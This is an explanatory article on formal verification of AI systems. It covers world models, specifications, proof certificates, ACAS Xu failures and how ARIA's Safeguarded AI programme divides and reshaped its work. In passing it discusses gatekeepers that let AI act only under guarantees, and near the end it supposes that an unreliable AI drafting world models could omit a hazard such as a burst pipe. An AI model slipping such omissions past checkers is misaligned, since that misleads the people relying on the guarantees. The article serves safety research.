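# Formally verified AI systems: how research programmes divide the work among theory, backends, interfaces and sociotechnical integration

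## What it means to verify an AI system

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system has a stated property in every case the model allows. Chip makers and software engineers used it long before anyone tried it on AI. Intel lost $475 million because the first version of its Pentium processor divided two numbers incorrectly in very rare cases. The company then developed tools that check its arithmetic circuits for all possible data, according to *Advances in Artificial Intelligence Require Progress Across all of Computer Science* (2017).

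Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, extended the idea to systems that learn. They define verified AI as the goal of designing AI-based systems with strong, ideally provable, assurances of correctness against mathematically specified requirements. The procedure they describe takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property, and returns "yes" if the system satisfies the property in that environment or "no" if it doesn't. A "no" typically comes with a counterexample, which is a run of the system that violates the property. Some tools also provide a proof with a "yes".

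### Testing and proof

A test runs the system on one input, so engineers can only infer how it will behave on inputs they haven't tested. Wing (2020) points out in *Trustworthy AI* that no one can test every input in a very large or infinite set one at a time. A proof establishes that a property holds for every input in the set. How much this matters in practice depends on how rare failures are and whether the test inputs resemble those the system will later receive.

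One example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers proposed compressing its very large table of turn commands into 45 small neural networks. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined that version under the favourable assumptions of perfect sensors, instant obedience to every command, and an intruder flying straight at constant speed. They simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch produced about 17 near-collisions on average. When the aircraft were also closing vertically, the average was 0.07, so at least 93 of the 100 batches had none, and a tester who ran only one batch would very probably have found no near-collisions.

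Bak and Tran then worked backwards from the collision states, computing which earlier states could lead to them, and usually found a real failure within a minute. Their search also found failures under conditions that random sampling missed. In one failure with vertical closing, the protected aircraft flew at 964 feet per second, while none of the failures in 150 million random runs of that kind involved a speed above 343.

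They also obtained a proof for protected aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, after checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. But the proof applies only to a version of the system that rounds its inputs to a grid, not to the original networks.

Testing has a second weakness, which is that its results may not hold when conditions change, and more samples cannot fix this. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without its test driver intervening. Its failure rate is then probably below one in a million miles, as long as road conditions stay the same. If human drivers learn to push in front of autonomous cars, that estimate no longer holds. A proof has the same weakness, since it is worth little if it depends on drivers being polite and they are not. But to write the proof, somebody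 has to state that assumption explicitly, which lets others object to it.

### The parts of a guarantee

A water tank is enough to show the parts. A neural network reads the level once an hour and corrects it. Let x be the deviation from the target level, in decimetres. Each hour the deviation changes according to

x → x + u(x) + w

where u(x) is the correction that the network chooses and w is a random disturbance, drawn afresh each hour from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1 (one centimetre). At the start x = 1, so the water stands ten centimetres too high. The owner will accept at most a 2% chance that |x| reaches 10, a full metre off target in either direction, within 24 hours.

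The network u is the **controller**, the component that chooses actions. The update rule, together with the distribution of w, is the **world model**: a mathematical description of the controller's surroundings and of how its actions change them. The owner's condition is the **specification**, a precise statement of which behaviours are acceptable, here with a maximum probability of harm:

P(|x| ≥ 10 at some hour up to 24) ≤ 0.02

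Whether this inequality holds depends on both the controller and the world model. The same network could pass with centimetre disturbances and fail with larger ones.

Someone who has worked out that the inequality holds can supply a **proof certificate**, a data object that lets others confirm the claim using a **checker**, a program that accepts or rejects certificates. Checking a certificate usually takes far less work than finding it. Similarly, the factors of a large number may take months to find, but anyone can check them by multiplying them together. The checker must be sound, meaning that it never accepts a false claim. It may reject true claims, which wastes effort but doesn't endanger anybody. If the checker is sound, untrusted software, including AI, can search for certificates. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can do the checking, so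 people need to understand only the checker, not the system or the proof.

Sampling would work well on this tank. If 149 simulated days pass without the deviation reaching 10, a statistician can rule out a failure chance above 2% with 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million clean runs, which a computer could still manage for a model this small. A harder problem is that all those runs use the same noise distribution, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and nobody knows whether that is the real value.

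For that reason a serious guarantee covers a class of world models. Wing argues that a property of a learned model should hold neither for one data distribution nor for all conceivable ones, but for a specified class of them. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, takes up her suggestion and defines correctness in roughly these words: for every model in the class, the probability of harm is at most a stated limit. In symbols, with M for the class, m for a model in it and ε for the limit,

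for all m in M: P_m(harm) ≤ ε

The tank's class M has a single member so far, and ε is 0.02. If M contained every normal disturbance distribution with a standard deviation between 0.1 and 0.2, the certificate would have to hold for the worst of them. This approach is appealing when the evidence does not justify any single distribution, because nobody has to say how likely each member is.

The **trusted base** is everything that the guarantee depends on but the proof does not establish. For the tank, it includes the class of disturbances, the accuracy of the level sensor, and the assumptions that the pump follows the network's commands and that nothing goes badly wrong between hourly readings. It also includes the checker and the owner's judgement that a metre is the deviation that matters. Wing makes the general point that a verifier has to assume the environment model and the property are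 correct before the work can begin.

Arithmetic also belongs on the list. Many verification algorithms reason about exact real numbers, while computers run networks in rounded, finite-precision arithmetic. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that earlier rounds allowed a small numerical tolerance when judging counterexamples. In principle, one tool could then prove a property, another could "refute" it, and both answers would count as correct. The organisers have tightened the rule, but they concede that cases very close to a boundary can still fall on either side, depending on the numerical details of how the network runs.

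Small doubts about the world model add up quickly. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most δ at each step, a property proven for n steps warrants confidence of at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. If δ is one in a thousand per hour for the tank, that bound over 24 hours is 0.999²⁴, or about 97.6%. The remaining 2.4% is more than the total risk the owner was willing to accept.

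### Networks, systems and software

People use "verified AI" for at least three different achievements, and evidence for one often gets quoted in support of another.

Verifying a neural network means proving something about its outputs for a given range of inputs. In the competition that Ladner and colleagues organise, each problem consists of a network, a condition on its inputs, a condition on its outputs, and a time limit. Tools gain 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one, which suggests how seriously the field takes unsoundness. After seven annual rounds, Ladner and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem. One of their benchmarks is an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The vision transformers in the set, which share their basic architecture with language models, have only two or three layers because the team that proposed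 them reduced their size to make verification manageable.

Verifying a system that contains a network means proving something about what happens in the world when the network acts. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) observes that the tools in the competition treat networks in isolation, and *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) treats control systems as a separate line of research, with specifications over the states of the physical process under control. The tank example shows why this separation matters. The property "whenever x is between 5 and 10, u(x) is negative" is meant to ensure that the network always lowers the water when it is too high. A network that outputs −30 throughout that range satisfies the property, but within an hour it leaves the water about two metres or more below target.

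ACAS Xu has the same gap at full scale. Researchers check, for example, that its networks command a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran stress that such a property does not prove that the aircraft will miss each other, because that depends on how the protected aircraft responds and what the networks command next. In one failure they found, the protected aircraft was already moving clear when the system turned it back into the intruder's path.

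Proofs about whole systems are harder to obtain, but the specifications can be easier to write. Nobody has a formal definition of recognising a pedestrian, whereas "keep a minimum distance from every object while moving" is quite easy to formalise and does not mention the learned component. Seshia and colleagues therefore recommend specifying the behaviour of the whole system without exactly specifying its learned parts.

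In *using AI to verify ordinary software*, the object of the proof is a conventional program, and AI only helps to write the program or the proof. People have produced such proofs without AI. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) cites seL4, a complete operating-system kernel checked mathematically against a formal specification. Dalrymple and colleagues propose having language models translate programs from C into Rust, with a proof that the old and new versions do the same thing. The world model then consists only of conditions on the program's inputs and assumptions about what an attacker can do. If a sound checker accepts the proof, it holds however unreliable the language model was. But the proof covers only the program and gives no assurance about what the language model will do in its next task.

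### The Guaranteed Safe AI framework

The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, whose seventeen authors include Seshia and Wing, brings several earlier research agendas under one definition. An AI system counts as guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee based on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification should encode society's limits on risk, ideally set by collective deliberation. The verifier must provide a proof, a probability bound or something comparable, relative to the world model. The world model should cover all potential future effects of the system that bear on the specification and, where feasible, include too many possibilities rather than too few. Covering all these effects is probably the most demanding condition, because a proof can't account for an effect that the modellers never thought of.

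In the paper's formal version, a policy π maps the history of observations and actions to a probability distribution over next actions. A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what comes next, such as a credal set, which is convex. The specification ψ assigns each pair (π, m) a number between 0 and 1, which the verifier computes or estimates. The system qualifies if that number lies in a permissible set. For the tank, ψ(π, m) is the probability of reaching 10 within 24 hours, and the permissible set runs from 0 to 0.02. "Verifier" is broader than "checker" here because it covers whatever produces the guarantee, including the search for a proof.

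Dalrymple and colleagues grade the options for each component by how much safety they would give if somebody made them work.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in training data and design | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Intuitions of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned generator of causal models, testable against human-made ones | Natural language, read by a black-box AI | Standardised tests |
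| 3 | Probabilistic causal models, fully audited by experts | Hand-written, for limited properties | Randomised tests from templates |
| 4 | Models proven to be sound abstractions of physical laws | Logic at the top, with neural components for some human concepts | Automated search for failures, using inputs and outputs only |
| 5 | None; the specification covers all possible worlds | AI-written parts, all audited by people | Automated search that also uses internal states |
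| 6 | | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties | Probabilistic search that would cover every input given unlimited time |
| 7 | | Everything humans might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known bound on what a finite search leaves uncovered |
| 9 | | | Sound upper bound on the probability of failure, including full proof |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

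Strong guarantees need a verifier at Level 8 or above, so even very extensive testing is not enough on this scale. Level 10 is optional where a formal proof exists, because a small checker can read the proof. The paper allows a single system to mix levels, for instance with rigorous models of its sensors and weaker models of the people around it. But a high level in one column cannot make up for a low level in another. For example, a Level 9 proof over a Level 1 simulator only proves something about the simulator.

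One objection is that the world is too complicated to model well enough. The paper replies that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by the right amount, and that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, so it is better to state them openly. Both replies seem sound, though a guarantee may be useless if it is weakened enough. The paper also argues that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. This is less convincing, because such a model could exist inside a network in a form that no expert can audit, and the higher levels require auditable models.

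In the paper's worked examples, the specification for code translation is nearly ready to formalise, at least for simple programs, but the one for a household robot includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", which restates the goal without making it precise.

The tank is one of the easier cases. Its specification belongs at Level 3. Dalrymple and colleagues would place a hand-built world model at Level 4 or 5, though by their own descriptions of the levels, an update rule that an engineer wrote and peers reviewed looks more like Level 3. The tank's verifier has no level yet because nobody has produced a certificate for u.

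## How programmes divide the work

Getting a certificate for the tank takes several kinds of work. Someone has to define a language that can express the update rule, the 2% limit and the proof. Someone else has to build software that stores and checks them. The owner needs help to see what a 2% limit would allow. And if the neighbours' cellars flood whenever the tank overflows, it isn't obvious that the owner alone should choose the limit.

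ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme assigns theory, backends, interfaces and sociotechnical integration to separate research areas. The £59 million programme began in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. Other programmes with similar aims divide the work differently, and some leave out sociotechnical integration altogether.

### ARIA's four areas

ARIA's current programme thesis, written in May 2026, sets a question for each area. An earlier thesis from 2024 explains in more detail what the areas would pass to one another.

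Researchers in the theory area study how to widen the range of systems that people can model, write safety specifications for and find certificates about. They start from existing modelling languages, such as differential equations and Markov processes (in which the next state depends only on the present one and on chance). They are looking for a common framework for all of these, so that a model of an epidemic lockdown could feed into a model of electricity demand. They should then hand on a reference definition of the new languages, covering the grammar, the exact meaning of every statement and the rules for combining models. In 2024 ARIA planned to judge the theorists largely by how much they built on each other's work and how much other people built on theirs.

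The backend area, which ARIA now calls infrastructure, covers how to model, store, query and analyse these objects efficiently. Its requirements come from the theorists. In 2024, ARIA planned to pay one or two software organisations to work out those requirements, make a much larger award if that went well, and then measure the finished software against the requirements. AI systems would submit a neural network to the backend with a proof about it. If the proof were wrong, the backend would return a counterexample or an informative error message.

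Work on interfaces, which ARIA now calls human-AI interaction, concerns how people and AI can write and review formal objects together. It works on the backend's contents and sends back models and specifications that people have examined. It also includes monitoring deployed systems in case incoming data stop matching the world model. In 2024 ARIA wanted users from across the programme to review the interfaces. Under the more ambitious test in the 2026 thesis, a few people should be able to direct and check what a far larger fleet of AI agents produces, and have good reason to rely on it.

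Sociotechnical integration covers how to make the resulting capabilities beneficial, trustworthy and governable. Under the 2024 plan, its researchers would use the interfaces to view guarantees computed in a separate machine-learning area. They would also design processes for groups of stakeholders to agree on acceptable risks and decide whether to deploy a system. ARIA's funding plan included some yardstick of success for each of the other three areas but none for this one. Under the yardstick in the 2026 thesis, the specifications should be "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection", and the institutions that rely on certificates should have the legitimacy and accountability to act on them.

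None of these tests contains a number, even though the programme aims to produce quantitative guarantees. It may be hard to judge in 2027 whether an area has succeeded, because ARIA hasn't specified how large the fleet of agents must be or who decides what a public would endorse on reflection.

Across the three objects that make up a guarantee, the areas have these tasks:

| Area | World models | Specifications | Certificates |
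|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Define languages for systems that mix discrete and continuous change, chance and plain ignorance | Define a language for limits on the probability of harm, including comparison with what would have happened if the AI did nothing | Define a format that can hold many different kinds of proof |
| Backend | Store models as structured objects, with versions and branches | Store specifications in the same way, next to the models they refer to | Check certificates, and keep the counterexamples when they fail |
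| Interfaces | Help people and AI write and correct models; watch for data that don't fit | Draw out what stakeholders want; expose edge cases and hidden assumptions | Show people what a proof guarantees, with sample runs of the system |
| Sociotechnical integration | No separate task | Design fair ways to set risk limits and combine conflicting preferences | Make certificates usable by people who did not produce them, without exposing private information |

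In 2024 ARIA described sociotechnical integration as the only one of the four areas that did not deal with all three objects, since certificates were outside its remit. The 2026 thesis includes them. A regulator who receives a company's proof needs good reason to believe that it applies to the system the company is actually selling.

Work would pass through these areas more than once. Suppose monitoring shows that the tank's hourly disturbances have a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 0.1. An engineer changes that number in the world model, and the old certificate no longer applies. A person or an AI system then has to find a new certificate that the backend will accept. If no certificate exists for the 2% limit, the owner and perhaps the neighbours have to choose between a better controller and a higher limit.

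### How the plan changed

ARIA's 2024 plan had three technical areas, each meant to address a particular doubt. "Scaffolding", which contained the theory, backend and interface work, addressed the doubt that anyone can formally specify what safety means in the real world. The machine-learning area addressed the doubt that training an AI system to meet such a specification could ever be competitive. It had to produce, in simulation, a controller with proven risk bounds that performed better than uncertified ones and coped better with adverse events. The applications area addressed the suspicion that the economy would adopt mainstream AI instead. It had the most concrete test of the three, because an organisation had to be running a safeguarded system in production.

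ARIA put sociotechnical integration in the machine-learning area in the first version of its thesis, published in February 2024. It probably did so because, as it acknowledged, a recipe for AI that provably obeys any specification could do damage if the specification ignores the people it affects. Later that year ARIA moved the work into scaffolding, arguing that successful applications would depend on the work and that it suited several academic groups publishing openly. The machine-learning work, by contrast, was to go to a single organisation with strong security, which would keep much of its research private. Sociotechnical integration was therefore no longer part of the machine-learning area when ARIA gave up on that area.

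That happened in November 2025. ARIA had earmarked £18 million, about 30% of the programme's money, for one non-profit entity, and had funded a first phase in which up to five teams spent three and a half months writing full proposals. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with the programme's then director, David Dalrymple, explains why no team got the award. Every leading model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI capabilities, were consistent with this. He now expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the needed abilities without ARIA's help. He told colleagues that he would probably select nobody, and they decided to stop after ARIA's chief technology officer asked what would happen if they did.

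ARIA moved the £18 million into scaffolding, which it has since renamed tooling. It also widened the goal of the tools from control of physical systems to software, hardware, groups of AI agents and less formal kinds of knowledge. Before this increase, the backend and interfaces had a combined budget of £14.2 million for an expected three to six teams, according to *ARIA*, Innovate UK Business Connect's notice for a call that ran from February to April 2025. By May 2026 ARIA had committed all its funding for tooling.

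ARIA changed the applications area next. In April 2025 it had chosen nine teams to do preparatory work (University of Oxford, 2025). It let those projects run to their scheduled end but dropped the planned second phase, which would have applied safeguarded AI to physical systems. It turned instead to cybersecurity, where eight projects now share £22 million. ARIA explained that the original plan had relied on the possibility that developers would not make high-risk, dual-use AI openly available, and that this had turned out to be wrong.

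Dalrymple led the programme for almost three years. ARIA (2026) reported that by the end of April 2026 he had handed over to Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist since before its launch, and stayed on as an adviser. Kathleen Fisher, who had earlier led a programme on verified software at DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, became ARIA's chief executive in February 2026. Ammann's thesis, published in May 2026, has only two technical areas, tooling and applications, and the four areas in the table are parts of tooling.

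### The gatekeeper aim

The biggest change in that thesis is to the programme's purpose. The original goal was the gatekeeper, a system that lets another AI system act only where a guarantee covers the action. ARIA hoped to show that gatekeepers worked well enough for the main players in AI to agree to use superhuman systems only through them.

ARIA supported this hope with a simplified game. Each player chooses whether to commit to using superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees until the period of acute risk is over. The outcome depends on how many years of research such systems require and what share of the profit from unconstrained AI the players can earn in the meantime. ARIA estimated that players currently expect 30 years and 3%, which makes cooperation unattractive to everyone. If a successful programme changed those expectations to 13 years and 6%, the game would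 become a stag hunt, in which cooperating is each player's best choice as long as the others cooperate too.

It is hard to know how far to rely on those figures, since they describe perceptions and the game is very simple. A stag hunt also has a second stable outcome, in which nobody cooperates because nobody expects anyone else to. Even complete technical success might therefore have changed little without a lot of diplomacy.

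By May 2026 ARIA thought a timely international consensus was less likely and had turned to what it calls societal resilience, which includes hardening software and critical infrastructure. By August it had also moved the programme from a funding area named Mathematics for Safe AI to one named Trust Everything, Everywhere. The plans for physical systems still include something like a gatekeeper, in which a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller would receive one certificate for their combined behaviour. But the programme no longer needs everybody to agree, because verified software can protect whoever installs it even if nobody else does.

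### Other programmes

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry's 2016 agenda divides the problem into five challenges: modelling the environment, specifying what the system should do, modelling systems that learn, building scalable computational engines, and designing systems that are correct by construction. All five have some counterpart in ARIA's 2024 plan. Correct-by-construction design is closest to the training of verifiable controllers, which ARIA assigned to the machine-learning area and then cancelled. The agenda has no separate challenge for interfaces or sociotechnical work. People appear mainly as a hard-to-model part of the environment, such as a driver who shares control of a car with the software.

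DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, which dealt with physical systems that have learned components, divided the work by stages of the system's life. Engineers make a provisional safety case at design time, then monitor the system in operation and update the case as the system and its surroundings change. ARIA's run-time monitoring has the same purpose, but ARIA makes it one of several tasks in the interface area. DARPA's stated goal does not cover who decides how much risk is acceptable, perhaps because a military customer already has a chain of command for that decision.

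PROVERS, another DARPA programme, deals with conventional software, not AI systems. It aims to let software engineers who are not specialists in formal methods produce and maintain proofs as part of their ordinary work. Usability is therefore central to the programme, which gives it a strong counterpart to ARIA's interface area. But its users are engineers, not the owners who have to decide on a risk limit or the neighbours who have to live with that limit.

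AISEC (AI Secure and Explainable by Construction) comes closest to ARIA's work on sociotechnical integration. This British university project, led by the computer scientist Ekaterina Komendantskaya, brought together legal scholars and programming-language researchers. One of its topics was whether a chatbot reliably admits to being a machine when asked. This work only partly corresponds to ARIA's because it starts from what the law requires, while ARIA also aims to find out how affected people should set the requirements. ARIA lists Komendantskaya and another AISEC investigator, Robert Atkey, as leaders of one of its theory projects.

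Of these programmes, only ARIA's gives the setting of risk limits an area of its own.

### The case for four areas

The fourfold split makes sense only if researchers can hand models, specifications and certificates to one another without much loss. Certificates are the easiest to hand over, since a sound checker can verify them regardless of who produced them. World models are harder because they must be readable enough for teams of people to audit and precise enough for machines to reason about, so a choice that suits the theorists can make the interface designers' job very difficult. Neural networks raise a similar problem, since theorists treat them as continuous functions, but the backend needs access to their internal structure to store and analyse them efficiently.

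ARIA expected the tooling areas to "overlap substantially". It issued a single call for the backend and the interfaces, and its web page presenting the teams, *Funded projects*, groups the two under "Platform". This looks sensible, but it means the boundary between them is more useful for explaining the programme than for running it.

ARIA also assumed that theory had to come first. It funded the theorists before anyone else, and it refused to build in any one existing modelling language because that would limit what the tools could later describe. Its most ambitious comparison for the theory is with the relational model of data, which Edgar Codd proposed in 1970 and on which others later built the database language SQL.

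One objection to general foundations is that they can arrive too late, or that engineers can do without them. ARIA partly accepted this objection early. After feedback on its first thesis, it moved preliminary work on applications from last to second in its funding sequence, so that practical needs could shape the tools sooner. The current applications area pays teams to use existing methods. Engineers have already verified a serious piece of software, the seL4 kernel, without a universal modelling language. A common language would matter more for systems that combine software, physical processes and chance, where separate models have to work together.

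The reference definition apparently hasn't appeared yet. ARIA wants it to be a single document about as long as a dissertation, and in late September 2026 still described it as the "intended output" of the theory area. In August ARIA listed 22 theory projects, 15 active and 7 closed, and the seven were still closed in September. The closed projects may not have failed, since ARIA had planned from the start to fund theorists for one or two projects each and let them change direction every few months. But the programme had only about fifteen months left in late September, and ARIA's original sequence had the backend teams taking their requirements from the theory.

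With the machine-learning area gone, the programme depends on general-purpose AI to find the proofs. ARIA can let other companies build the provers and switch whenever a better one comes out. Dalrymple expects the developers of leading models to train them on ARIA's open-source tools, because a checker that requires correctness in all cases is harder to fool than a set of tests. As evidence of how fast the models are improving, ARIA cites an experiment by the research institute Epoch AI in which Claude Opus 4.6 reimplemented a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a task estimated to take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks.

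That experiment is about writing software, though, and a model that programs well may still fail to prove that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. ARIA concedes that such an exact proof may not be feasible. It is counting on certificates that are neural networks, which AI systems would train and a small checker would verify.

Better proof search would leave two further gaps. First, the cancelled area was also responsible for training controllers that are easy to verify, along with backup controllers for when verification fails. If the tank's network is unsafe, no prover can produce a valid certificate for it. General-purpose AI may also learn to train safer networks, but that is a separate bet. Second, AI systems will help write the world models, where no checker can catch an omission. An unreliable system could leave a burst pipe out of the tank's world model, and every later proof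 would then describe a tank whose pipes never burst. ARIA lists the reliability and alignment of AI systems among its open questions, and asks whether it can assume that leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

Finally, the division of labour assumes that people can judge specifications. As machines take over the search for proofs, ARIA argues, trust comes to rest on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so that is where human attention should go. This is a reasonable way to use a scarce resource. Whether people are good at the job is less clear, even when the specification is one line long. The tank's owner accepted a 2% chance of failure per day, which may have sounded strict. If every day carried the full 2%, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in a year would be

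1 − 0.98³⁶⁵ ≈ 0.999

or 99.9%. An owner who wanted the tank to last for years has approved something close to certain failure.

An interface could prevent this mistake by showing the yearly figure next to the daily one. Other mistakes are harder to catch because stakeholders often can't put their goals into words, or each knows only part of what matters, and because AI agents may draft specifications much faster than anyone can read them. An interface also can't resolve a disagreement about what to do if the owner and the neighbours both already understand the 99.9% figure.

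## World models: describing the surroundings mathematically

The tank's world model fits on one line, x → x + u(x) + w, because it leaves out most of what happens at a real waterworks. The level changes continuously between the hourly readings, and engineers describe that change with differential equations. A pump that switches on and off makes the tank a hybrid system, one that changes smoothly until an event changes the rules. An engineer might track spare parts from order to installation with a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move from place to place as events occur. The hourly update is a Markov process, and the controller is a neural network. Each kind of model has its own notation and software, and specialists in one often don't know the others.

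When ARIA invited proposals for theory projects in April 2024, it called this fragmentation part of the problem. It wanted a language, or a small family of languages, that could express all of these models and some twenty other kinds. It also wanted the language to handle a network with 100 million parameters without treating it as a black box, so that proofs could use the network's internal structure. ARIA cared more about how briefly the language could describe a system than about how fast a computer could analyse the description. In its 2026 thesis, ARIA calls the goal a "common substrate" and wants it to cover systems whose states are infinite in number, not discrete, and not describable by a finite list of coordinates.

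### Chance, choice and ignorance

A substrate of this kind must represent several types of uncertainty, because a proof must treat them differently. The simplest is randomness with known probabilities. For example, if the tank's hourly disturbance has a standard deviation of 0.1, the probability that it exceeds three centimetres in either direction is 0.27%.

Now suppose a neighbour has a tap on the tank that can draw up to four decimetres an hour. No known frequency describes the neighbour's decisions, so the model should use nondeterminism, which means that it lists what the neighbour can do and the proof must hold for every sequence of choices. An engineer who instead models the tap as a fair coin flip each hour will calculate a probability of one in 17 million that it stays open all day, but a neighbour who is filling a swimming pool will leave it open all day.

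Not knowing the right distribution is a different kind of uncertainty. Perhaps the disturbances do follow a normal distribution, but the engineer knows only that the standard deviation lies between 0.1 and 0.2. At 0.2, the probability of a disturbance above three centimetres is 13.4%, about fifty times the earlier figure. Averaging the two probabilities gives 6.8%, which is only half the true risk if the standard deviation is 0.2. The engineer has no basis for averaging them, which would make sense if somebody had picked the standard deviation by tossing a coin.

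People seem to distinguish known probabilities from unknown ones. Liell-Cock and Staton (2026), in *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely*, recall a puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are green or blue in unknown proportions. When asked to bet on a colour, most people choose red. No single distribution can justify preferring red to both green and blue, because green and blue would each need a probability below one third, but their probabilities must add up to two thirds.

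ARIA's list also includes partiality, where a model leaves some cases undescribed. If the tank's model has no rule for a broken sensor, the probabilities of the outcomes it describes add up to less than one. A cautious verifier has to treat the missing probability as the probability of harm.

### Credal sets

A credal set is a convex set of probability distributions: whenever it contains two distributions, it also contains every weighted mixture of them. In place of one probability for an event A, a credal set K gives a lower and an upper one:

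lower P(A) = min of p(A) over all p in K

upper P(A) = max of p(A) over all p in K

Liell-Cock and Staton illustrate this with a robot that has to make two successful moves to reach its goal. Each move succeeds with probability between 0.6 and 0.9, so the robot reaches the goal with probability between 0.6² = 0.36 and 0.9² = 0.81. A specification that limits harm has to use the upper probability.

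For the tank, the theory area only replaces the standard deviation of 0.1 with a range from 0.1 to 0.2. The credal set also contains mixtures of those normal distributions, but they don't raise the worst-case probability of harm, because a mixture's probability of harm lies between those of its components.

Credal sets become awkward once a model has several parts. Suppose the tank has a relief valve that should absorb sudden inflows and sudden outflows, which are equally likely. The valve sticks with a probability q that nobody knows. If it sticks, an inflow leaves the water 10 centimetres too high and an outflow leaves it 10 centimetres too low. The average error is

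½ · 10q − ½ · 10q = 0

whatever q is. If one valve handles inflows and another handles outflows, with unrelated unknowns q₁ and q₂, the average error can lie anywhere between −5 and +5 centimetres.

Liell-Cock and Staton (2024), in *Compositional imprecise probability*, use an example with the same structure to show a fault in the standard mathematics of credal sets, which gives the one-valve answer if the description mentions the valve before the surge. If the order is reversed, it gives the two-valve answer, because it lets a later unknown depend on everything that came before it. The order in which an engineer writes down two unrelated facts should not matter. But simply adding that requirement fails too, because together with the ordinary rules for if-then-else it implies that the one-valve and two-valve models are equal.

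Liell-Cock and Staton give every unknown a name. If the same name appears in two branches, both refer to the same valve, and different names refer to different valves. They prove that combining models in this way never gives wider bounds than the standard method and can give tighter ones. They also prove that their system of equations is maximal, meaning that any further equation would either equate models with different credal sets or remove the ability to combine models freely.

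Their 2026 paper turns this into a small programming language, whose compiler rejects a program that accidentally uses one name for two unknowns in sequence. Their exact method is slow because it needs one calculation for every combination of extreme values, so each new unknown doubles the work. If the tank's standard deviation were either 0.1 or 0.2 all day, two calculations would be enough, but if it could change every hour there would be 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million. A faster method calculates with ranges throughout. Its bounds always contain the true ones, but it does not track which unknowns are the same, so it returns −5 to +5 even for the single valve. Liell-Cock and Staton wrote the paper to demonstrate the language, not its performance. The largest speed test they report is an urn with fifteen colours and thirteen unknowns, and a power grid would have many more unknowns than that.

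### Building large models from small ones

ARIA asked for three ways of combining models, and the waterworks needs all of them.

Switching between modes lets the rules change. The engineer writes one rule for normal operation and another for a burst pipe that loses six decimetres an hour:

x → x + u(x) − 6 + w

Next, the engineer states how a switch can happen. The switch might have a known probability each hour, or it might be nondeterministic, as when a digger could hit the pipe at any time. Finally, the engineer has to define what carries over from one mode to the next, which here is the water level when the pipe bursts. According to ARIA, one of the theory projects, led by Amar Hadzihasanovic, aims to do this for Petri nets whose places, events and interactions change with the mode.

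When systems run in parallel, their models must be consistent at the shared boundary. If a pipe joins two tanks, each tank's model includes the flow through the pipe. The combined model allows only behaviours in which the two flows match, so whatever leaves one tank enters the other. Neither tank is the input or the output, since water can run either way.

The remaining method uses one system's output as a parameter in another. For example, a weather model's prediction could set the standard deviation in the tank's model to 0.1 for calm or 0.2 for a storm.

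Combining models is easier than combining guarantees about them. Suppose the network removes half of any deviation each hour, so that u(x) = −x/2. A single tank that starts ten centimetres too high will be within a centimetre or so of its target after a few hours, apart from fresh disturbances. Now let two such tanks pump their surplus into each other. Without disturbances, their deviations x and y change as follows:

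x → x/2 + y/2

y → y/2 + x/2

If both tanks start one decimetre too high, they stay that way forever, because each passes half a decimetre to the other every hour. Each controller works in isolation, but the two fail when connected. Disturbances make this worse, because no water leaves the pair and nothing returns the total surplus to zero.

### Diagrams and categories

Many of the theory projects use string diagrams, which are drawings of boxes joined by wires. In the diagram for one hour of the tank, a wire on the left carries the current level, x, and splits in two. One branch enters a box for the neural network, which outputs the correction u(x). A separate box with no input outputs the disturbance w. An addition box takes the correction, the disturbance and the other branch of x, and the wire leaving it on the right carries the next hour's level. Twenty-four copies joined end to end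 represent a day.

A string diagram could be an engineer's whiteboard sketch, but it is also a formula. Sliding the disturbance box above or below the network box changes the drawing but not the process it describes, and a fixed set of equations determines which other changes preserve the process.

The ARIA-supported paper *Graded String Diagrams with Applications in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Sarkis and Zanasi, 2025) adds another kind of wire, which leaves the bottom of a box and represents an unknown choice. The single relief valve then has one box with such a wire, and the box's output splits to serve both cases, while two valves have a box each. For a version in which every value is true or false, the paper gives a complete set of equations, meaning that two diagrams describe the same process exactly when the equations can turn one into the other. Software could therefore in principle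 simplify a model without changing its meaning. The diagrams can also show causal interventions, such as forcing a valve open instead of observing that it is open. An earlier theorem about predicting an intervention's effect from observations still holds in these diagrams.

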